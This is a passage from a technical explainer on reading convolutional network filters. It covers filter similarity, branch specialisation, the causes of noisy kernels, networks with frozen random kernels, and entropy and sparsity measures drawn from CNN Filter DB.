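Small kernels can have sizeable similarity scores by chance. If two filters each have *n* independent random weights, their similarity is typically about 1/√*n* away from zero, which is 0.33 for nine weights and 0.05 for the 363 weights of an AlexNet filter. The near-zero kernel from the discussion of display scales has a similarity of 0.26 to the edge kernel, which is no more than chance would typically produce at this size.

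When two filters have a score of −1, each one's response is the other's with the sign changed. A ReLU sets negative responses to zero, so each filter passes on exactly what the other loses, and neither is redundant. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* that trained networks contain many such pairs. For each AlexNet filter, they looked for the filter in the same layer with the most negative similarity to it, then did the same for random filters.

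Many filters in AlexNet's first layer had a partner that looked like their photographic negative. Their scores were clearly more negative than those of random filters, for which the most negative score expected among 96 filters of the same size is about −0.13. The effect faded gradually over the five convolutional layers. Random weights are a rather weak baseline, though, because trained filters are smooth, and smooth patterns resemble each other's negatives more often by chance.

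In a second experiment, Shang and colleagues replaced the ReLU with CReLU, which outputs both max(0, *z*) and max(0, −*z*) for each response *z*. One filter can then provide what otherwise takes a pair. In a network trained on ImageNet with CReLU in its first four layers, the pairs were gone and the scores matched those of random filters. This supports the idea that the ReLU causes the pairing, although the network wasn't AlexNet, and a ReLU version of the same network would have been a cleaner comparison.

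The error rates fit the same explanation. On CIFAR-10, a CReLU network with half as many weights had an average error of 9.44%, compared with 10.20% for the ReLU version. On ImageNet, using CReLU in the first four layers cut the error from 41.81% to 39.82%. Extending it to seven and then nine layers raised the error to 39.97% and 40.15%, even though each extension added weights. Deeper filters had shown less pairing, so there was less to gain from using CReLU in those layers.

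The next layer can also make use of separate positive and negative responses. As a striped pattern slides past a Gabor filter, the response varies as cos φ, where φ is the stripes' offset, and the ReLU removes the negative half of each cycle. Adding the rectified response of the filter's negative gives |cos φ|, which still drops to zero twice per cycle. Adding a second pair, shifted by a quarter of a wavelength, gives |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which stays between 1 and 1.41. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* describes second-layer units of roughly this kind, which combine Gabor filters of similar orientation with their negatives. They respond to an edge almost regardless of its exact position or which side is darker.

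### Families, copies and shifts

Similar filters can also form a family that covers a range of cases. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that many first-layer filters are the same apart from rotation, scale or hue. Deeper layers of InceptionV1 contain families too. Ten units detect curves at different orientations, and mirrored pairs become common in the middle layers. Some families are missing members.

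Different transformations can produce the same filter. Turning a red–green edge by 180° has the same effect as swapping its two hues. Turning the grey edge kernel by 180° gives its negative, so the kernel belongs to both an opposite-phase pair and a rotated family. A light bar on a dark ground is unchanged by a 180° turn, whereas its negative is a dark bar on a light ground.

To check whether kernels form a rotated or mirrored family, one can rotate or flip one kernel and recompute its similarity to the others. For deeper units, Olah and colleagues rotate the images that activate one unit and check whether the other units respond in turn. They also trained a network that had to learn half its units in 16 rotated versions. It developed curve and fur detectors like those InceptionV1 had learned without this constraint, although its accuracy was very poor because they hadn't tuned it.

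Shifted copies of a filter are easy to miss if one compares filters only in their original positions. The rows (0, −1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1, 0) have a similarity of −0.5, but sliding one of them by a pixel raises it to 1. Computing the similarity at every offset finds these copies.

Olah and colleagues note that convolutional networks mostly don't need to learn shifted copies of a filter, because convolution applies each filter everywhere. But AlexNet's first layer applies its filters only every 4 pixels, so a copy shifted by 2 pixels adds information by responding to edges at positions the original skips. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* found a correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and how well a network has learned to shift its responses when the image shifts. This suggests that shifts matter, but it doesn't show that networks use shifted filters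 to handle them.

A redundant copy has a similarity near 1 without any turning or sliding. Removing it is the decisive test, provided one compensates for the loss. Suppose one filter has weights *w* and bias *b*, its copy has *cw* and *cb* with *c* positive, and the next layer gives them weights *v*₁ and *v*₂. Then

$$v_1\max(0,w\cdot x+b)+v_2\max(0,cw\cdot x+cb)=(v_1+cv_2)\max(0,w\cdot x+b).$$

Deleting the copy and changing the other filter's outgoing weight to *v*₁ + *cv*₂ gives exactly the same output. Without that change, deleting even a perfect copy would weaken the next layer's input and make the copy seem important.

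The same procedure gives different results for the other relations:

| Second filter | Similarity as drawn | After deleting it and adjusting the outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Near 1 | No change |
| Negative | Near −1 | The network misses edges of the opposite sign |
| Shifted copy | Varies | No change away from borders if the stride is 1 and the next layer's kernels reach far enough; otherwise some positions are lost |
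| Rotated or mirrored version | Varies | The response to one orientation weakens |

Overall accuracy can stay high after a rotated filter is lost, because filters at neighbouring orientations partly compensate. The diagonal kernel has a similarity of 0.67 to the vertical one, so it still responds to vertical edges. Measuring responses to the lost filter's orientation is therefore a better test than counting classification errors alone.

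### AlexNet's colour split

The distribution of filters can reveal how a network was built or trained. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on two graphics processors and divided its early layers between them. Their plot of the first-layer filters shows mostly grey Gabor filters on one processor and mostly slowly varying colour filters on the other, although nobody had assigned them that way.

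Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that the split reappears whenever AlexNet is retrained. It also appears in other architectures with divided early layers, and in networks trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs. They suggest a feedback loop. If one branch happens to start with slightly more colour filters, colour becomes more useful to its next layer, which favours still more colour filters.

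"Branch Specialization" looked for the same division in an undivided InceptionV1. It applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in which units connect strongly to which, to the absolute weights between the first two convolutional layers. The leading pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate units by frequency. This suggested that a network with four branches would divide by both colour and frequency. A small network trained to test this developed a high-frequency grey branch, a mid-frequency mostly grey one, a mid-frequency colour one and a low-frequency colour one. The result matched the prediction, but it comes from a single small network.

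The specialisation also occurs in later layers. In one InceptionV1 layer of 480 units, all 30 curve-related units are in a branch of 96. Random placement would produce this less than once in 10²⁰ cases. The branch has larger kernels than its neighbours, which could help explain the curves, but the corresponding branch one layer earlier has equally large kernels and specialises in colour.

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, describe the earlier observations as qualitative and analyse how gradient descent produces branch specialisation. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to look for it in five later layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's responses as combinations of a few patterns, which helps when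 individual units each respond to several unrelated things. Bozoukov reports examples of specialisation in all five layers and evidence that it is consistent between them.

### DeepCluster's colour filters

In another case, the filters pointed to a problem with the training input. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet without human labels. Their method, DeepCluster, groups images by the network's responses, trains the network to predict each image's group, and repeats. When they trained it on ordinary RGB images, most first-layer filters captured only colour.

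Caron and colleagues considered detecting colour a poor use of the first layer, because colour usually contributes little to recognising objects. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) similarly reports that convolutional networks can reach most of their performance without absolute colour information. When Caron and colleagues passed the images through Sobel kernels first, the learned filters acted as edge detectors.

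The RGB result is more informative because Sobel filtering removes colour from the input. It also means that the weights in a drawn filter apply to edge responses instead of pixels, which changes how the drawing should be read. In one dimension, for example, applying a fixed edge filter (−1, 0, 1) and then a learned filter (1, 2, 1) is the same as applying (−1, −2, 0, 2, 1) to the pixels. The learned filter looks like a bright blob, but the combined filter detects edges.

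Drawing the first-layer filters exposed the colour problem. For deeper layers, Caron and colleagues switched to optimised inputs, following the method of *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. They optimised each image to activate the chosen filter more than others in its layer, and showed the results beside the nine photographs, out of a million, that activated the filter most. Deeper layers seemed to respond to larger textures, but some filters in the last convolutional layer appeared only to repeat textures from earlier layers.

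### Do separately trained networks learn the same filters?

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starts. They removed AlexNet's division of filters between processors, so the architecture no longer imposed any grouping. The four networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (58.65% to 58.84%). Because the order of filters within a layer is arbitrary, they paired units across networks by how strongly their responses correlated over the validation images.

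The first layers matched well but not completely. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, while the best match for others had a correlation of only about 0.3. The share of units in one network without a match above 0.5 in another was:

| Convolutional layer | Units without a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

These figures compare responses, not weights, and the two comparisons can give very different results. If two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, a unit that takes input only from the left pixel and one that takes input only from the right have weights with a cosine similarity of 0, but their responses have a correlation of 0.9. A match above 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the two filters would look alike when drawn.

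The measure may also count two Gabor filters with the same orientation and wavelength as unmatched if their phases differ, because it compares responses at the same position. Before the ReLU, two filters a quarter of a wavelength apart can together reproduce any phase in between, because cos(φ + δ) = cos δ cos φ − sin δ sin φ. So if two networks learn different phases, predicting one unit in one network may take several units from the other.

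Li and colleagues tested whether several units in one network could together predict a unit in another, using a penalty that pushed most of the prediction weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units was enough to predict a unit fairly well. In the third to fifth layers, prediction was poor even without the penalty, for reasons they didn't fully understand. At least in the first layer, separately trained networks seem to be more alike in the range of patterns they cover than in their individual filters.

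## What does noise in a kernel indicate?

Not every trained filter shows an edge, a wave or a patch of colour. Some look like static, with neighbouring weights that jump between light and dark in no visible order. Stanford's course on convolutional networks teaches students to treat this as a warning sign: well-trained networks usually have smooth filters, and noisy ones may mean that training stopped too early or that weak regularisation let the network overfit. (Regularisation here means a penalty on the weights during training, not a penalty on an optimised image. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones.)

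This is a sensible first guess about a first layer, but a noisy-looking kernel can also be a dead filter, a filter that detects real fine detail, or a near-zero kernel drawn at full contrast. Some accurate networks even include kernels that were never trained and so are pure noise. The drawing alone can't distinguish these cases, but a few simple measurements usually can.

### Weights left over from the random start

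Training starts from random weights, so every kernel looks like static at first. By default, the PyTorch library draws each weight uniformly from the range −*a* to *a*, with *a* = 1/√*n* for a filter of *n* weights. Each weight has variance *a*²/3 = 1/(3*n*), so the squared weights add up to about 1/3 and the filter's norm starts near 0.58 whatever its size.

Training removes some of this noise as it reduces the loss, or error, but it acts only weakly on the finest noise when the images are photographs. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels with correlation 0.9, the pattern (1, 1) picks up 19 times as much variance as (1, −1). Noise that alternates from pixel to pixel therefore barely changes the response, so the gradient that would reduce it is small.

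*Weight decay* does the rest. At each step it shrinks every weight by a small fraction:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta g,$$

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the decay and *g* the gradient of the loss. If *g* is zero along some component of the filter, nothing maintains that component, and it shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ every time. Over a whole training run, the fraction left is about exp(−λ*S*), where *S* is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps.

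Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, give settings that can supply realistic numbers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 passes through the data, in batches of 256, while the learning rate fell from 0.01 towards zero. With 50,000 training images, that makes 14,700 steps at an average rate of 0.005, so *S* is 73.5. They also used a momentum of 0.9, which carries most of each step over into the next and multiplies the total movement by about ten. The effective *S* is therefore 735:

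| Weight decay λ | Fraction of an unmaintained component left |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (their setting) | 0.0006 |
| 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 0.0001 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1 |

Both halves of the Stanford rule follow from this formula. With weak decay, most of the initial noise remains at the end of training. With the stronger decay setting but only five passes through the data, 38% would remain.

Decay shrinks useful components much less, because shrinking them raises the loss. Suppose the loss near its minimum is (*h*/2)(*w* − *w*\*)², where *h* measures how much the component matters and *w*\* is its best value. Decay and loss then balance at *w* = *hw*\*/(*h* + λ). With λ = 0.01, a component with *h* = 0.1 keeps 91% of its best value, while one with *h* = 0.001 keeps 9%.

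The cosine similarity between a noisy filter and its own initial weights shows whether the noise is left over from initialisation. A value near 1 means that training never gave the filter a new pattern. Weight decay doesn't affect this check, because it multiplies all the weights by the same number. At λ = 0.01, a filter that receives no gradient from the loss would shrink from a norm of 0.58 to about 0.0004 and still have a similarity of 1. If each filter is displayed on its own scale, this one would look exactly as it did before training. A near-zero kernel magnified by the display is therefore often also a leftover from initialisation, and printing its norm reveals how small it is. Where batch normalisation follows, the norm to print is the one after multiplying by γ/*s*. If the initial weights weren't saved, rerunning the initialisation with the same random seed usually recovers them.

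### Dead filters

A dead filter outputs zero for practically every input. With pixels from 0 to 10, the earlier edge kernel has a largest possible response of 40, so with a bias of −50 the sum never rises above −10 and the ReLU always outputs zero. A small change to the weights leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and training on the loss can no longer change the filter. Weight decay can't revive it either if it shrinks the weights and the bias by the same factor, because the sum keeps its sign.

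A filter that dies early in training looks noisy because it keeps most of its random initial pattern. One that dies late may look perfect, like the edge kernel with its bias of −50, because the drawing doesn't show the bias. The Stanford course lists an excessive learning rate as a possible cause of dead filters, since one oversized step can push the bias far below zero.

To check whether a unit is dead, one can run a few thousand images through the network and count how often the unit's output is positive. If it never is, the unit is dead, and deleting it doesn't change the network's output on those images. A unit that responds at only one position in a thousand may be a specialist.

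Units can also die in later layers. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained networks on images with arbitrary labels and then retrained them on other images. They found that the later layers had specialised in the first task, which left more ReLUs inactive and could slow the second round of training. They list several remedies from earlier work, including wider or shallower networks, connections that skip layers, and ReLU variants that keep a small slope for negative sums.

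### Overfitting

A network can fit its training set by memorising it, and accidental details of individual images help tell them apart. This suggests that filters in an overfitted network should look noisy. Training on random labels is an extreme test, because the labels have no connection to the images and the network can only memorise them.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, ran this test on two kinds of network. In the one without convolutions, some images were consistently easier to fit than others after one pass through the data, even with random labels. This suggested that the network was using patterns shared by several images. The other was a small AlexNet-style network trained on CIFAR-10, with 200 first-layer filters of 5×5 pixels. Arpit and colleagues presented pictures of these filters as support for the same interpretation,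 but did not back them with a measurement. Maennel and colleagues later gave a reason to expect structure in filters like these.

The proof assumes that the image patches follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and that the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Reversing the sign of one principal component in both the patches and the initial weights therefore leaves their distributions unchanged. The labels are unrelated to the images, and gradient descent works the same way on both versions, so trained weights are just as likely to appear with that component reversed. The correlation between the weights' values along that component and along any other must then equal its own negative, so it is zero. Taken together over many training runs, the filters therefore have the same principal components as the patches.

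Real photographs aren't Gaussian, so Maennel and colleagues also trained 70 networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels and pooled their first-layer filters. The leading components of the filters resembled those of the image patches. The resemblance wasn't obvious in single filters, so someone viewing the drawings one by one could easily miss it. In a smaller network, it held for real labels as well as random ones, presumably because a tiny patch contains very little information about what an image shows.

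A network that has memorised its training labels can still have structured filters, so structure doesn't prove that the network has learned anything useful about those labels. Overfitting appears as a gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on held-out images. Removing a noisy filter and measuring both accuracies again can test whether that filter contributes to the gap. If only the training accuracy falls, the filter was probably helping the network memorise. Retraining with stronger weight decay is a slower and less specific check, because decay also removes remnants of the random initial weights.

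### Real use of fine detail

A filter can also have abrupt weights because it detects abrupt changes in the image. The row (1, −2, 1) gives 0 on a flat area and 4 on the alternating pixels (1, −1, 1). Such a row looks like noise when drawn as part of a larger filter, but smoothing it away would stop the filter from detecting those changes.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) showed in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* that networks can depend on detail this fine. They split CIFAR-10 images into low and high spatial frequencies, in one case at 12 cycles per image, which puts stripes that repeat more often than about every 2.7 pixels in the high-frequency part. For eight test images they selected, the 18-layer network ResNet-18 correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which people can barely see anything, but misclassified the low-frequency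 part, which looks almost identical to the original.

It is less clear how much of this detail is useful on new images. A network trained on the high-frequency parts alone reached 98% accuracy on its training images but only 10% on ordinary test images, which is chance level for ten classes. Training on the low-frequency parts gave 75%. The comparison is somewhat biased against the high frequencies, because the test images also contained low frequencies that were absent from the first network's training images.

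Wang and colleagues also compared training on real labels with training on shuffled ones. After one pass through the data, the network trained on real labels classified about 40% of the training images correctly from their lowest frequencies. The network trained on shuffled labels learned hardly anything from those frequencies and seemed to treat coarse and fine detail alike. This somewhat supports the link between noise and memorising, but the experiment tested the network's outputs on filtered images rather than the appearance of its kernels.

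One can test whether a single filter really uses fine detail by blurring the held-out images to see whether its response drops sharply, then removing the filter to see whether held-out accuracy falls. If both happen, the fine pattern was helping the network's accuracy.

### Smoothing kernels on purpose

A network that relies on detail people can't see could be easy to fool. An *adversarial example* is an image with small changes chosen to make a network give the wrong answer, and adversarial training adds such images to the training data. Wang and colleagues drew the first-layer kernels of a ResNet-18 trained this way and found that neighbouring weights were more alike than in an ordinary network. Smoothness is hard to judge by eye in 3×3 kernels like these, but the difference was clearer in another network with 5×5 kernels.

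Does smoothness itself make a network robust? Wang and colleagues tested this by smoothing the first-layer kernels of finished networks without any retraining. They added to each weight ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours, and repeated the outermost weights where a neighbour was missing. The table gives accuracy for ρ = 1, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range:

| Network | Clean images | One-step attack | Repeated attack |
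|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 63.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 43.5% | 40.3% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8% | 35.6% | 33.7% |

Smoothing made the ordinary network a little more robust and much less accurate. Against the repeated attack, its accuracy was still below the 10% that guessing would give, and far below that of the adversarially trained network. Against attacks three times as large, the smoothed ordinary network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one, at 7.8% versus 3.8%, but neither was of practical use.

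The smoothing formula explains part of the loss on clean images. With ρ = 1, it turns every row of the edge kernel into (−8, 0, 8). The result still detects vertical edges, but its response to the black-and-white edge patch rises from 40 to 240, a scale that later layers never received in training. Smoothing does more damage to a checkerboard kernel with rows (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1). All nine weights become 1, so the next layer receives a measure of brightness instead of fine detail.

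Adversarial training changes every layer, and smooth first-layer kernels may be only one visible consequence. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels, but that networks with smooth kernels aren't always robust. They also limit their argument to the first layer, since deeper kernels don't act directly on the image.

In a newer test, *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey, 2025) used networks whose spatial kernels stayed at their random starting values while training adjusted only the mixing between channels. In one of these networks, the ConvMixer, smoothing the random kernels raised accuracy under the strongest attack by over 25% in relative terms and did not lower accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy probably held up because the channel mixing learned to work with the smoothed kernels, whereas Wang and colleagues changed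 the kernels after training.

But the learned kernels in the ordinary ConvMixer were already smooth, and Cazenavette and colleagues had found learned kernels less robust than random ones in their tests on ResNets. They conclude that smoothness can't be what makes learned kernels fragile, and suggest that these kernels may exploit statistical shortcuts in the data. The advantage of random kernels disappeared once both kinds of network had adversarial training.

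### Good networks with random kernels

Networks with frozen random kernels are the best evidence that noisy kernels don't necessarily mean poor training. Gavrikov and Keuper froze every spatial kernel in standard architectures at its random initial values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, four of the networks, including ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2, lost only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy compared with normal training, but others lost at least 16. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost 35 points, while the remaining networks lost 3 to 8.

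The successful networks have 1×1 convolutions after their spatial ones. A 1×1 convolution doesn't look at neighbouring positions. It only forms weighted sums of the channels at each position, and because convolution is linear, a weighted sum of responses equals the response of a weighted sum of filters:

$$\sum_j v_j\,(w_j * x) = \Big(\sum_j v_j w_j\Big) * x,$$

where \* stands for convolution. Take the two-pixel kernels (3, 1) and (1, 2). Neither detects an edge, since both contain only positive weights. But −0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second is (−1, 1), which does. In the same way, nine random 3×3 kernels on one channel are almost certain to be independent, so some combination of them gives any 3×3 kernel exactly, including the Sobel kernel.

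Gavrikov and Keuper tested this explanation by placing a 1×1 layer directly after each spatial convolution in a modified ResNet-18, with nothing in between. The *expansion factor* is the number of spatial filters per output channel. ImageNet accuracies, from one run each, were:

| Expansion factor | Frozen random kernels | Learned kernels |
|---|---|---|
| No added 1×1 layers | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| 1 | 61.28% | 71.82% |
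| 8 | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| 64 | 72.46% | 71.94% |

A 3×3 filter with *c* input channels has 9*c* weights, so building any such filter requires 9*c* independent random filters. A layer with equally many input and output channels therefore needs an expansion factor of 9, which is consistent with the small gap at a factor of 8. On CIFAR-10, a small network with frozen kernels and a factor of 128 averaged 91.89% accuracy over at least four runs, compared with 91.60% for the unmodified network with learned kernels.

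That lead is tiny, and it depends on a purely linear combination. When Gavrikov and Keuper put batch normalisation and a ReLU between the two layers, as most real networks do, learned kernels scored 94.72% and random kernels 93.26%. Random kernels also fell further behind as kernel size grew from 3×3 to 9×9, although using more combinations closed the gap. Large learned kernels vary mostly in the centre, whereas mixtures of independent random weights vary equally everywhere and never become as sharp.

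As the expansion factor rose, one combined first-layer filter changed from noise to a green square and then to a smooth green blob, while the separate kernels still looked like noise. The network effectively applies the combined filter to the image when a 1×1 layer directly follows, so that filter is the one to draw. With a ReLU in between, no single combined filter exists, and noisy kernels may still be useful components.

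Some sets of fixed kernels work much better than others. Cazenavette and colleagues gave each channel of a ResNet its own random kernels and came close to the accuracy of full training, and the gap closed as they widened the network. Accuracy dropped sharply when all channels shared the same nine random kernels. It collapsed with kernels that only copy each pixel and so can't combine neighbouring positions. The researchers suggest that varied random kernels work because together they respond to many frequencies, which the 1×1 layers can select from.

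Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, compared random kernels with deliberately chosen ones. Their network reused the same 16 3×3 kernels in every layer and learned only the 1×1 weights. On Flowers102, a flower photograph dataset with 2,040 training images, frozen random kernels reached 73.98% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-18 at 73.40%. Frozen edge kernels reached 80.66%. When training could also adjust the kernels, those that started as edges reached 80.11% and those that started at random reached 74.54%. Random kernels were usable, but on this small dataset they scored more than six points below edge kernels when frozen, and adjusting them over 300 passes of training didn't close the gap.

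Linse and colleagues also made optimised inputs for the network with frozen edge kernels. These contained recognisable flowers, faces and motorbikes, and at the output layer the shapes seemed clearer than those from ResNet-18. The team picked the images by hand, so the comparison is only suggestive. But plotting the 16 kernels could not have shown any of these objects, because every layer used the same kernels, whatever the dataset.

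Learning individual spatial kernels also added very little accuracy in a much stronger network whose frozen kernels were structured instead of random. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) describes training ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional network, on ImageNet with its spatial kernels frozen to eight patterns. Accuracy was 82.70%, compared with 82.79% when all kernels were learned. Idealised mathematical versions of the eight patterns gave 82.55%.

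### Diagnosing one noisy filter

This example filter and its measurements are invented. The filter is in the first layer of an ImageNet classifier and has 7×7×3 weights. It looks like coloured static, while the other 63 filters in the layer look clean. It is followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU, which is nonlinear, so its weights can't be merged with those of later layers into a single filter to draw.

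1. **Norm.** After multiplication by γ/*s*, the filter's norm is 0.7 and the layer's median is 0.9. The display hasn't magnified a near-zero kernel.
2. **Response rate.** The output is positive at 31% of positions in 5,000 held-out images, so the filter isn't dead.
3. **Initial weights.** The similarity to the starting weights is 0.12, where chance alone would typically give about 0.08 for 147 weights. The square of 0.12 is 0.014, so only 1.4% of the filter's squared norm lies along its starting pattern. A similarity of 0.9 would have pointed to too little training or too little decay.
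4. **Removal.** Replacing the output with its average value lowers training accuracy from 84.0% to 83.1% and held-out accuracy from 76.0% to 75.2%. The filter helps on new images almost as much as on old ones, which counts against memorising. Using the average instead of zero avoids blaming the filter for a change in the next layer's baseline.
5. **Blurred images.** When the held-out images lose all stripes shorter than three pixels, the filter's response varies only 15% as much as before.

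The noisy kernel most likely detects fine detail, and the network benefits from it. Photographs from a different source would help show whether that detail comes from the objects or from compression in the dataset's images.

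## How can variation and noise be measured across a whole network?

The five checks in that example settle one filter at a time, and a large network has millions of kernels. Surveying them all requires numbers that a program can compute from the weights alone. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, proposed two for each layer. *Variance entropy* measures how evenly the differences between a layer's kernels spread over independent patterns, and *sparsity* is the share of kernels that are almost zero. They applied these measures to 647 public models, with 21,436 convolutional layers and 1,464,797,156 kernels, all of size 3×3. (The paper calls these kernels filters.)

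### Variance entropy, step by step

Take a layer with 64 input channels and 128 output channels, which has 8,192 kernels.

1. Write each kernel as a row of nine numbers. The layer becomes a table with 8,192 rows and nine columns.
2. Subtract each column's average from that column. The rows now show how each kernel differs from the layer's average kernel.
3. Find the nine principal components of the table, ordered by how much the kernels vary along each.
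4. Divide the variance along each component by the total. This gives nine shares, *a*₁ to *a*₉, which add up to 1.
5. Compute the entropy, counting a share of zero as contributing nothing:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i\log_{10}a_i.$$

If the shares are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, with nothing left for the other three components, the terms are 0.151 + 0.140 + 0.100 + 0.100 + 0.065 + 0.065, or about 0.62. Some other cases:

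| Kernels in the layer | Shares | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern at different strengths | 1 | 0 |
| The tilted edges 2*V* + *H*, 2*V* − *H* and their negatives, from the earlier example | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Edge kernels at every angle | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Independent random weights | Nine shares of about 1/9 | About 0.95 |

The maximum is log₁₀ 9, or 0.954. Gavrikov and Keuper interpret a value near 0 as a sign that a layer's kernels are near-copies of one another, and a value near the maximum as a sign of too little training.

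Both interpretations can be wrong. Edge kernels at every angle are varied and useful, but they are all mixtures of a vertical and a horizontal edge, so their entropy is only 0.30. Conversely, if every kernel in a layer has one weight of 1 or −1 and eight zeros, with all nine positions and both signs equally common, the nine columns have equal variance and no correlation. The entropy is then 0.954, the same as for static, even though each kernel only copies one input pixel or its negative.

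### The randomness threshold

A small layer of random kernels has uneven shares by chance. For example, two kernels can differ along only one direction, so their entropy is 0 however random they are. A fair threshold must therefore depend on the number of kernels, *n*.

Gavrikov and Keuper found one by simulation. For each power of two from 2 to 2²¹, they drew that many kernels from a standard normal distribution, computed the entropy, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then fitted a curve to the lowest values:

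$$T(n)=\frac{1.26}{1+e^{-0.89(\log_2 n-2.30)}}-0.31.$$

They call a layer random if its entropy is above *T*(*n*).

| Kernels in the layer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.90 |
| 256 | 0.94 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 |

As *n* grows, the exponential term approaches zero and the threshold approaches 1.26 − 0.31 = 0.95, just under the maximum. Because the curve follows the lowest values in the simulation, it should flag nearly every untrained layer, but the simulation doesn't show how many trained layers it would also flag.

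The approach has worked in at least one case with a known answer. Knowing how random kernels are distributed helped Gavrikov and Keuper find and remove models in the collection that had failed to load their trained weights.

### Sparsity

A kernel counts as sparse if all nine of its weights are near zero. In a later paper, Gavrikov and Keuper give the cut-off as one hundredth of the largest absolute weight in the layer. If the largest is the edge kernel's weight of 2, the cut-off is 0.02, so the near-zero kernel from the discussion of display scales is sparse.

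The cut-off has the same weakness as drawing a layer on a single brightness scale. One stray weight of 250 would raise the cut-off to 2.5, and the edge kernel would count as sparse. Where batch normalisation follows, one should also multiply each filter by its γ/*s* before counting, as one does before drawing.

### What the 21,436 layers look like

Entropy averages 0.69 over all layers and falls from about 0.75 in the earliest to 0.5 in the deepest, so kernels become less varied with depth. Sparsity averages 12% but is very uneven across layers. In 56.5% of layers, fewer than one kernel in a hundred is sparse. In another 9.9%, more than half are, and these layers account for at least 40% of the average. Sparsity changes much less with depth, ranging from 9.9% to 14%, and is highest in the last fifth of the network.

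Gavrikov and Keuper also studied networks larger than their task required. They trained standard architectures on small datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the smallest versions already performed almost perfectly and larger ones performed little better. These networks had many more sparse kernels than ImageNet classifiers, especially in deeper layers. Entropy fell with depth in all the classifiers, but it fell faster in the CIFAR networks and came close to 0 in some deep layers.

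ImageNet photographs are also larger, and many different teams trained the ImageNet models, so this comparison doesn't isolate task difficulty. Comparing the two CIFAR datasets comes closer. Each has 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels, and the networks and training settings were identical, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. The CIFAR-10 networks had more sparse kernels and lost entropy faster, which supports the idea that an easier task leaves more of a network unused. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that such networks could be pruned, but they didn't test this by removing kernels.

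Models trained on medical scans were also unusual, with extreme sparsity in the last 80% of their depth. The collection has only four CT, three MRI and nine X-ray models, so the effect of the scans is hard to separate from that of the particular networks.

To see how these differences develop, Gavrikov and Keuper saved the kernels of a ResNet-9 after every ten passes through CIFAR-10. At the start, the kernels had a bell-shaped distribution along every principal component. During training, the spread along the main components stayed about the same while the spread along the minor ones shrank, as one would expect from weight decay. If nine components start with equal variance and six of them fall to a tenth of it, entropy drops from 0.95 to 0.72.

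### Random-looking kernels in GAN discriminators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Gavrikov and Keuper's *CNN Filter DB* lists the variance shares for several groups of kernels, after scaling each kernel so that its largest absolute weight is 1. The entropies below are calculated from those rounded shares. They describe pooled, rescaled kernels, so they aren't directly comparable with the layer averages above.

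| Group | Largest share | Smallest share | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kernels | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Models trained on fractal images | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| First convolutional layers | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| GAN discriminators | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The discriminators' kernels are almost indistinguishable from random ones by this measure, even though Gavrikov and Keuper regard the training as successful. They had seen the same pattern in a smaller collection, described in *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022). They attribute this to the discriminator being "confused", since by the end of successful training it can no longer tell generated images from real ones.

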